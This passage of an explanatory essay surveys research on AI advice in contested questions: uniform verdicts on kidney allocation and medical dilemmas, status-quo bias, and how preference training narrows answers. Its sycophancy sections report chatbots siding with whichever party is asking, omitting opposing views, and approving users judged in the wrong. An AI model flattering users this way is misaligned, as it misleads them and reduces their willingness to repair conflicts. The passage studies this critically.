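Unlike a chatbot giving advice, the models in DOCKETBench had no user with a decision to make and did not have to reach a verdict. Without personas, they wrote an average of 26 to 54 claims per rule, depending on the model, far more than would fit in a normal chatbot reply. Their low agreement with unions therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot would advise a worker against joining one.

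GPT-5-mini's tendency to suggest amendments rather than raise objections seems more likely to carry over, although nobody has shown that it does. A model with the same tendency might respond to a question about the pedestrian plaza by suggesting clearer signs for the loading window, a longer notice period and a review after six months. These suggestions could all be sensible, and together they might mention drivers, merchants and disabled visitors, but they would leave out the view that the plaza is unfair and should not go ahead.

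## Giving the same verdict where people disagree

Suppose a chatbot's answer about the pedestrian plaza covers every view, names everyone affected and ends by recommending approval. If council members in a thousand other towns ask the same question and get the same answer, each of them learns about the full range of views, but they all receive the same recommendation. Variety across repeated answers determines what advice a whole population gets, so it matters more as more people consult the same model. People who take a hard choice to doctors, colleagues or relatives usually don't all get the same advice, because their advisers disagree with one another.

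### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a choice that earlier researchers had given to members of the public. Two patients need the same kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The only information given is each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis. Nine of the 14 pairs differ in a single respect, such as an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old. The other five differ in several, such as a 90-year-old who doesn't drink and a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day.

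The models date from 2024 and 2025. Each judged each of the 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1, for a total of 840 choices. The table shows how often people and eight of the models chose the less popular patient in a pair.

| Respondent | Choices against the majority |
|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
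| Gemma 3-27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.2% |

Llama's 0.2 percent is two choices out of 840. Judging by the counts in the paper's appendix, each model's percentage measures how often it departed from its own usual choice, so a low figure doesn't mean the model agreed with people. The ninth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is missing from this comparison but included in the others.

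Most models matched the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking, favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched it less reliably when the patients differed in dependents. People tended to favor the patient with more children to support, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of the families and that some models gave the families less weight.

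A model can repeat a choice 60 times without having a firm preference. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed in 36 percent of the pairs. Putting the pairs in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's choice in 43 percent of them. Nearly all of these reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices never changed.

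Raising the temperature didn't produce human-like disagreement either. At temperature 2, GPT-4o still made the same choice ten times out of ten on 12 of the 14 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish. Given two patients who differed only in drinking, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker every time at temperature 1 and the heavier drinker every time at 0 and 2. Temperature can't explain this reversal, because it never changes which option is most probable. Some other detail of the runs probably differed, such as the order of the patients.

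### One factor at a time

A second experiment tested how models combine several factors. The eight patient profiles varied by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Dickerson and colleagues compared the choices of 289 people on all 28 possible pairs with 30 runs of each model.

The models agreed with people about the two strongest and two weakest candidates. For the candidates in between, people mostly put age first but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. Both DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, whatever the other facts. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always chose the lighter drinker. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article about the study, Hosseini describes this as fixating on a single factor.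 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed factors with the setup, putting drinking first when they could see their earlier answers and age first when they couldn't.

The third set of cases came from a study of 150 people and included pairs on which they had disagreed. When one patient was better on every count, over 90 percent of people typically agreed, and so did the models. On the divisive pairs, most models often favored the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, while people cared more about time on the waiting list. The models differed most from people on the contested cases, where giving the same verdict every time hides the most disagreement.

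### Offering a coin flip

In all three sets of cases, the models had to pick a patient and could not express hesitation. Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose the coin flip about equally often across most of the pairs. The models hardly used it, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people did.

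The researchers then replaced the coin with four other options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or the respondent needs more information. The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no version made indecision common. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish, so this is poor evidence of moral hesitation.

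Someone might choose a coin flip because the two claims seem equal and a lottery treats them fairly, or, as Hosseini suggests, to avoid responsibility for the outcome. In either case, the person has openly declined to rank the patients. If a model instead picked each patient in half of its runs, each user would see a definite choice and no sign of doubt.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models whose weights are public: Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-14B and Gemma 3-27B. Their data came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained the models on 30 of each person's decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on predicting the remaining ten.

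| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

All four models predicted people's decisions much better afterwards. They moved closer to people's preferences about drinking and dependents, and began to choose coin flips, which none of them had done before. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had.

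Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding. If two people disagree about the same pair, no single prediction can be right for both. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical method, scored 78 percent with two options and 64 percent with three after training on the same data. Qwen's 77 and 66 percent may therefore be close to the best possible without information about the person deciding.

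Accuracy is also the wrong target for a model meant to reflect disagreement. Suppose 70 percent of people would give the kidney to the first patient. A model that always chooses that patient predicts a random person's decision correctly 70 percent of the time. A model that divides its answers 70 to 30, as people do, is correct only 58 percent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that models may need to be trained directly to match how people's choices divide.

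They also tried to make models imitate individuals by putting 20 of a person's past decisions in the prompt. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the person's other 20 decisions from 58 to 64 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 61 to 57 percent. Decision trees trained on the same 20 decisions averaged 77 percent, so the examples contained enough information to predict more accurately. Adding demographic details doesn't reliably restore the variety of people's opinions either. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that six models, given the profiles of 978 survey respondents, produced a narrower range of opinions than the respondents had.

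### Doctors and newer models

The kidney prompts asked for a choice in a fixed format, which left little room to discuss the other side. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, let models answer in ordinary prose. A language model drafted their 50 medical dilemmas from published cases, and physicians reviewed and often edited them. Each dilemma offers two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Twenty-five US physicians chose between the recommendations once, and 12 models chose ten times at temperature 1. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025.

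To measure how evenly the choices on a case divide, the researchers used entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share who choose the first recommendation. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the split is even. The median entropy was 0.855 for the physicians, equivalent to 18 choosing one recommendation and seven the other, and 0 for 11 of the 12 models.

A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82 percent of the cases. If a model's answers split 18 to 7, as the physicians' did on a typical case, it would be that consistent across ten answers only about 18 percent of the time. The models' answers also didn't vary more on cases where physicians disagreed more (average correlation −0.005). When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of answers still recommended one option.

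However, the answers mentioned on average 86 percent of the values at stake, such as the patient's autonomy or the duty to avoid harm, with each side of the dilemma counting equally. Mentioning a value is easy, and the answers tended to say more about the values that supported their recommendation. Still, this shows that a model can discuss both sides and give nearly everyone the same verdict.

These verdicts were less sensitive to presentation than the kidney choices. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions in three leading models, compared with 3 percent when the researchers asked again without changes. Reversing what those sentences implied changed 23 percent, so the models did respond to the content, but most decisions stayed the same. Other facts may have justified some of the unchanged decisions.

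### Verdicts that lean one way

In the kidney and medical studies, a model mostly gave the same answer to the same question. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina, 2026) reports that when leading models gave business advice, they almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's situation. Levina and two colleagues ran about 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), the models had to choose between two approaches, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. They tended to favor the long term and assisting workers, and often still did when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.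 *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary by the University of Duisburg-Essen, adds that detailed company descriptions weakened these preferences only modestly.

Uniform advice is a fault here only if the companies needed different advice. Most firms may do better by planning for the long term, and the published summaries give no expert verdicts for comparison. A harder test would include companies for which the unfashionable choice is plainly right, such as one that will run out of cash in two months. Telling that company to plan decades ahead would ignore its circumstances, even if the advice were consistent with what the model told other companies.

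Researchers at the University of Waterloo found that chatbots also lean towards whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their examples. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against pausing them. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

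The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers, which another model sorted. The chatbots recommended going ahead with existing plans about 70 percent of the time and with new ones 34 percent of the time. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

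ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario.

A tendency to answer "no" could explain part of this pattern. In the wind-turbine example, answering "no" preserves the status quo whether the question is about starting the pause or repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. They also favored inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did.

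Caution about change can be reasonable, because an existing policy has a track record and repealing it has costs that the stated trade-off may leave out. People show the same tendency. In an Irish experiment, *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those who read that it was planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. A chatbot with this bias might advise one council against building a pedestrian plaza and another against removing one, even if the two towns were alike.

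The lean doesn't extend to every subject. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) notes that the findings were clearest for policy, and ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating. GPT-5-mini seldom opposed new federal rules when it had to predict public comments, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Waterloo result, because predicting what others will say is a different task from giving advice.

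On personal questions, models may even lean towards change. Chen and colleagues sorted the values in their Reddit dilemmas into four broad groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. For each pair of groups, they calculated how often a model chose the option that served one over the other:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{times the model chose value } i \text{ over value } j}{\text{dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ conflict}}$$

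A group's overall score is the average of its rates against the other three. Benevolence and connection scored lowest on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash. All three models also favored growth over security, although growth and achievement were too close to rank. A person torn between a job abroad and a friend who needs them would thus be more likely to be told to go.

Security won more often on the women's advice forum than on the career forum, and growth won less often. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with those of people reading the same posts, so the results show which values the models favored in these dilemmas, but not whether they favored them too much. For example, someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may have described a friendship worth ending, in which case human readers would also choose growth.

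### Should a consistent adviser vary at all?

Giving consistent advice does not by itself make a person biased. A patient would be alarmed if the same doctor gave opposite recommendations for the same symptoms on Monday and Thursday. When an adviser decides who gets something scarce, consistency is also a matter of fairness, because people in the same position should get the same treatment.

Random variation would undermine this. If a model recommended the plaza 70 percent of the time to match public opinion, two identical towns would get conflicting advice 42 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). Neither council would know that the other had received different advice, or that its own depended on chance. This is a serious objection to treating distributional pluralism as a goal for individual advice.

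It also casts doubt on comparing one model with a crowd. The 17.3 percent in the kidney study measures disagreement between people, and any one of those people might have answered the same way 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a crowd is the right comparison for their purpose, because they want to know whether a system that many people query gives answers that match the range of human judgment. They say they are not treating a model as a population.

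Chandak and colleagues base their reply on scale. Suppose 1,000 patients face the dilemma that divided the physicians 18 to 7. If each patient sees one of those physicians at random, about 280 will hear the minority recommendation. If they all ask the same model, and it always gives the majority recommendation, none will hear the other one. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. An opinionated doctor does limited harm because patients can see other doctors, but when a model becomes the default source of advice, everyone gets the same recommendation.

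Uniform advice also makes mistakes harder to find. If a hundred towns consider a plaza and only some build one, they can later compare shop sales and ambulance times. They lose that comparison if all hundred follow the same recommendation, and any error in it affects every town.

How far this applies depends on whether different models agree. In the medical study, the models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave patient autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group. These estimates depend on how the researchers labeled the values in each case, but they suggest that a patient could get a real second opinion from another company's chatbot. Someone with a question about public policy or business strategy would gain less, because the models in those studies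 leaned the same way. None of these studies measured how many people act on the advice, so they don't show how much it changes what a population does.

A fixed answer can be acceptable even where people disagree, so the concern about scale, even if right, doesn't mean that models should randomize their verdicts. Kidney allocation is an example. In Fetzer's article, Dickerson says that people recognize when there is no single correct answer and settle on a procedure through open debate. The procedure may then be applied with perfect consistency, and patients who object can find out who chose it and argue for a different one. A model's consistent preference for lighter drinkers was not settled through open debate.

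Dickerson and colleagues recommend that people who use models to support ethically sensitive decisions be shown several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. All 1,000 patients could then read that most doctors would choose the first treatment, while a substantial minority, who put more weight on the patient's independence, would choose the second. The patients would still make different choices, but they would do so because they had different priorities.

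## Adopting the user's view as the only view

Suppose two flatmates, Mara and Jon, have quarreled because Jon's girlfriend now sleeps at the flat four nights a week. Mara wants the girlfriend to pay a share of the bills, but Jon says he pays rent for his room and can have guests in it. Each describes the quarrel to the same chatbot. It tells Mara that three people are using the hot water and that Jon should have consulted her, but tells Jon that a girlfriend is a guest, not a tenant, and that Mara is being controlling.

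The two verdicts are opposites because the chatbot adopted only the view of whichever flatmate was typing, which is a form of sycophancy. Neither flatmate can detect this without comparing the two replies.

A sycophantic model can look pluralistic when its answers are viewed in aggregate. If 60 percent of a town's residents want a pedestrian plaza, and each resident mentions their own opinion when asking about it, a model that always agrees will recommend the plaza in 60 percent of conversations. Its recommendations would match the split in the town's opinion, but it would not have shown any resident an opposing view.

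### Telling sycophancy from a fixed lean

A sycophantic model favors whichever flatmate is asking, whereas a model with a fixed lean favors the same flatmate whoever asks. For example, a model that generally puts personal freedom ahead of shared obligations favors Jon in both conversations.

Comparing the flatmates' real conversations would not be a fair test, because they probably reported different facts. Mara may have mentioned long showers, and Jon may have mentioned the groceries his girlfriend buys. Different verdicts could then be sensible responses to different stories. A better test uses one account containing both flatmates' facts and arguments, and changes only the last line, to "I am Mara", "I am Jon" or "I don't know either of them". The tester asks each version many times in fresh conversations. The effect of the asker is

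$$\text{asker effect} = p_{\text{Mara}} - p_{\text{Jon}}$$

where $p_{\text{Mara}}$ is the share of verdicts in Mara's favor when she asks, and $p_{\text{Jon}}$ is the share in her favor when Jon asks. The table shows invented results for four models.

| Model | Favors Mara when Mara asks | Favors Mara when Jon asks | Favors Mara when a stranger asks | Asker effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 95% | 5% | 50% | 90 points |
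| Fixed lean | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Some of each | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50 points |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

One quarrel cannot show that a chatbot has a fixed lean, because Mara may have the better case. The tester would need many quarrels in which the same values conflict but the merits vary. It also helps to record whether each reply gives the other side's reasons, because a reply can agree with Mara and still explain Jon's position fairly.

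### Both sides of the same conflict

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots for sycophancy in an early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*. They gave five chatbots, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But the researchers did not pair each opinion with its opposite, so some of the agreement may have come from the models' existing leanings rather than from sycophancy.

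Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, did use pairs. They took 1,591 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer of a post behaved badly, and chose posts whose writers the readers had cleared. GPT-4o then rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. Models had to say only whether the writer was at fault. A model that judges consistently should clear one writer and blame the other, so the score is the share of pairs in which it clears both:

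$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(p_i)\, c(p'_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the original post, $p'_i$ is the rewritten one, and $c$ is 1 if the model clears the writer and 0 if it doesn't. Eleven models, tested between March and September 2025, cleared both writers in 48 percent of pairs on average. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B.

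Faulty rewriting inflates these figures. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Counting only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49 percent for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.

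General leniency could also produce a high score. A model that cleared 70 percent of all writers at random would clear both sides in 49 percent of pairs ($0.7^2$). In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be a party to the conflict. The share of pairs in which both sides were cleared hardly changed, going from 40 to 35 percent on GPT-4o, from 68 to 64 on Llama 3 8B and from 67 to 68 on Llama 3.3-70B. Emotional validation of both sides fell much further, from 69 to 29 percent on GPT-4o. The user's involvement therefore seems to have affected the sympathy in the answers more than the verdicts. The models may have been lenient with everyone, or they may have followed whichever party's account they were given, since the third-person posts still told the story from one side. In either case, Mara would hear that she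 is right, because a chatbot normally gets its account of a quarrel from one user.

Most sycophancy research also tests models through developer APIs rather than the chat products the public uses. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs through both an API and a chat product, collecting the chat product's answers in May 2026. The table shows how often each model told both writers in a pair that they were not at fault.

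| Model | Programming interface | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For three of the four models, people using the chat product got the more sycophantic version. Klem and Peters suspect that the companies' standing instructions to be warm and supportive contribute to this, but their study design could not identify a cause. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because they submitted every pair to the chat products three times and 91 percent of the pairs got the same classification each time. But the posts are the ones Wang criticized, so the gaps between columns are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

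On public controversies, the amount of sycophancy again depends heavily on the model. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts, based on Wikipedia's coverage of controversial issues and designed to draw opposing stances from a model. A pair counts as consistent if the model takes the same stance in both answers or stays neutral in both. Consistency ranged from about 10 to 80 percent, and only Claude models reached high levels. A high score is evidence against sycophancy but not against a fixed lean, because a model that opposed the death penalty in every answer would be perfectly consistent.

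A chatbot can adopt a user's opinion even if the user never states it. *AI Pandering* tested this by having language models play users with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, both chatbots adjusted how much they agreed, how confidently they made factual claims and which news sources they recommended. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. Mara's description of Jon might likewise show which answer she hopes for.

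These results are compatible with the fixed leans in the previous section. The people in the kidney and medical prompts didn't take a side, so the model had no user's view to adopt. The same model could favor lighter drinkers whenever a neutral party asks and still agree with a heavy drinker who argues for a transplant.

### Fewer viewpoints once the user takes a side

A chatbot can side with the user and still give the other side's reasons. PluralEval, the method introduced in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, tests whether language models leave those reasons out. It uses WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads from Am I the Asshole and two forums on economics and politics.

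The method first splits each comment into separate claims, so "She should chip in, but you should have talked to him first" becomes two. It then groups claims that express the same opinion and summarizes each group to produce a list of the crowd's opinions on that thread. The researchers ask a model for a set number of opinions, such as ten, in a single reply. A second model judges which of the crowd's opinions the reply covers.

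When the researchers repeated the request with a statement of the user's belief, coverage fell because replies left out opinions that contradicted the user, even though the prompt still asked for a range of opinions. They ran this comparison only on threads with enough contradictory opinions, so the result applies to questions on which the crowd was divided.

GPT-4.1 also judged the popularity of opinions less accurately when the user stated a belief. In one test, it had to pick which of two opinions from an Am I the Asshole thread had received more votes. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when the user stated no belief and 71.2 percent of the time when the user stated one. In Mara's case, a reply might omit some of Jon's arguments and underestimate how many people would accept the rest.

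The judging model agreed with human raters on 80 percent of a sample of 100 pairs. Most of its errors were lenient, such as crediting a reply with an opinion when it expressed only a similar one. This probably overstates coverage, but it should have less effect on the comparison between replies with and without a stated belief, because the same model judged both. The crowd's list may also have gaps, because Reddit's users are not a cross-section of the public. The list would include the girlfriend's view, for example, only if a commenter had thought of it.

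People seeking advice usually ask what to do and rarely ask for ten opinions. The researchers left answers to that ordinary question for future work. Such answers have less room for opposing views to begin with, so the fall could be larger or smaller there.

### Effects on people in a conflict

Whether this matters to Mara and Jon depends on what they do after reading their replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied such responses in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They had first found that eleven models, including GPT-4o, explicitly approved of the user's actions in 51 percent of 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

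In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a model set up to either approve or disapprove of their behavior. Afterwards, participants rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table compares participants who got approval with those who got disapproval.

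| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was smaller than in the imagined conflicts, but these were real quarrels about which people already had opinions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

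The experiments had no neutral condition, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. It is also unclear who should have apologized in the live chat conflicts. According to the study's 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may therefore have been in the right, and disapproval would have misled those participants.

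In an exploratory analysis, the approving replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this omission may be why people became less willing to make amends, although they did not vary it separately from approval. An experiment could do so by having Mara read a reply that takes her side but explains why Jon feels intruded upon. If this made her more willing to talk to him than a reply that only takes her side, the omission would have an effect apart from the approval.

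Participants gave little sign of noticing a problem. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgment, although people trusted the labelled replies less. Many described the approving models as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

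## Why training and product design favour a single recommendation

The people who rate answers for a chatbot's developer may enjoy approval as much as the participants in those experiments did. If so, their ratings would teach the model to give approval. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), human raters, and the reward models that learn from them, sometimes score well-written agreement higher than correct disagreement. *PERSPECTRA* repeats the broader claim, accepted by many researchers, that training on human preferences favors one style of response and suppresses differences of opinion.

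A chatbot might also recommend a single course because most of the text it learned from favours one side, because developers designed it around one user, or because the user asked what to do. These explanations don't all account for the same fault, since the reason one answer omits a viewpoint may not explain why many answers make the same recommendation.

### The text a model learned from

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, should often pick a side on a yes-or-no question because many of the people it imitates do. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett put 434 short questions on controversial subjects to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They drew five answers to each question and had GPT-4 classify each one as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", and few presented both sides. Its five answers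 to a question also disagreed with one another more often than the chat version's did.

One-sided answers can therefore exist before any post-training, while consistency across answers mostly comes later. The comparison doesn't show that the text caused the one-sidedness, because the researchers didn't vary the text. The base model's answers were also less than a tenth as long as the chat version's, which left little room for a second view. Lake and colleagues add that their method can't detect views missing from the base model, and they consider such gaps an important reason why models represent some cultures poorly.

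There is better evidence about the sample answers that a base model learns to imitate in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on each of two public collections, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). They then asked the models 550 questions about values, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to estimate whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

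Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The training examples leaned the same way, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The same model took different positions after training on different examples, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning text can set a model's stance. It is weaker evidence about the range of viewpoints a model presents. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give answers that resembled refusals, and a model that imitates those answers may avoid a question without presenting any view on it.

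### How a 60 percent majority can become 98 percent

Suppose that 100 raters compare two answers to the plaza question. Answer A recommends approval and answer B recommends rejection. Sixty raters prefer A. Reward models usually convert such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for A and B. This probability is 60 percent when $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln(1.5) \approx 0.405$.

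The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the trained model's probability for each answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the model would earn most by giving the higher-scoring answer every time. With the penalty, the best solution has odds of

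$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained model would recommend approval, depending on the penalty and the starting model.

| Penalty β | Starting model recommends approval 50% of the time | Starting model recommends approval 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
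| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

If the starting model is evenly split between two answers and β = 1, the chatbot recommends each answer as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, an answer preferred by 40 percent of raters makes up about 2 percent of its recommendations.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80 percent of people prefer one answer, and a model trained at β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

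A small advantage in ratings is enough to make a model recommend the same option almost every time. If raters prefer answer A by 52 to 48, perhaps because it is slightly better written, then β = 0.01 turns an evenly split model into one that recommends approval 99.97 percent of the time. Users might take this for a firm view about public space, although it would reflect a difference in style.

The calculation assumes that the model can give only two answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution. It also assumes that nothing else affects the score and that users get samples at temperature 1. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. A chatbot can write any number of answers, and the reward model has to predict how raters would judge most of them.

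The raters' disagreement also has to be worth preserving. If the 40 who chose B had misread the question, favoring A more strongly would correct their mistake. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and that much of this may be random error.

Experiments support part of the theory. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with a modified penalty that controls variety separately from distance to the starting model. Its answers varied more, and their quality fell less than when the temperature was raised instead. This suggests that the usual penalty causes some of the narrowing, at least in general chat. Bhatia and colleagues varied β under two common training methods. With PPO, the model's stances moved further when β was smaller, as the formula predicts. With direct preference optimization (DPO), they moved further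 when β was larger, which the formula doesn't predict.

### What happens when raters differ

A reward model sees the answers and the raters' choices, but usually nothing about the raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes a rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. With $n$ possible answers, the count for answer $a$ is

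$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

This is the average share of raters who prefer $a$ when they compare it with each of the other answers. (The paper's version also compares each answer with itself, which doesn't change the ranking.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. In the table, 80 percent of users have high incomes, and the usefulness scores are invented.

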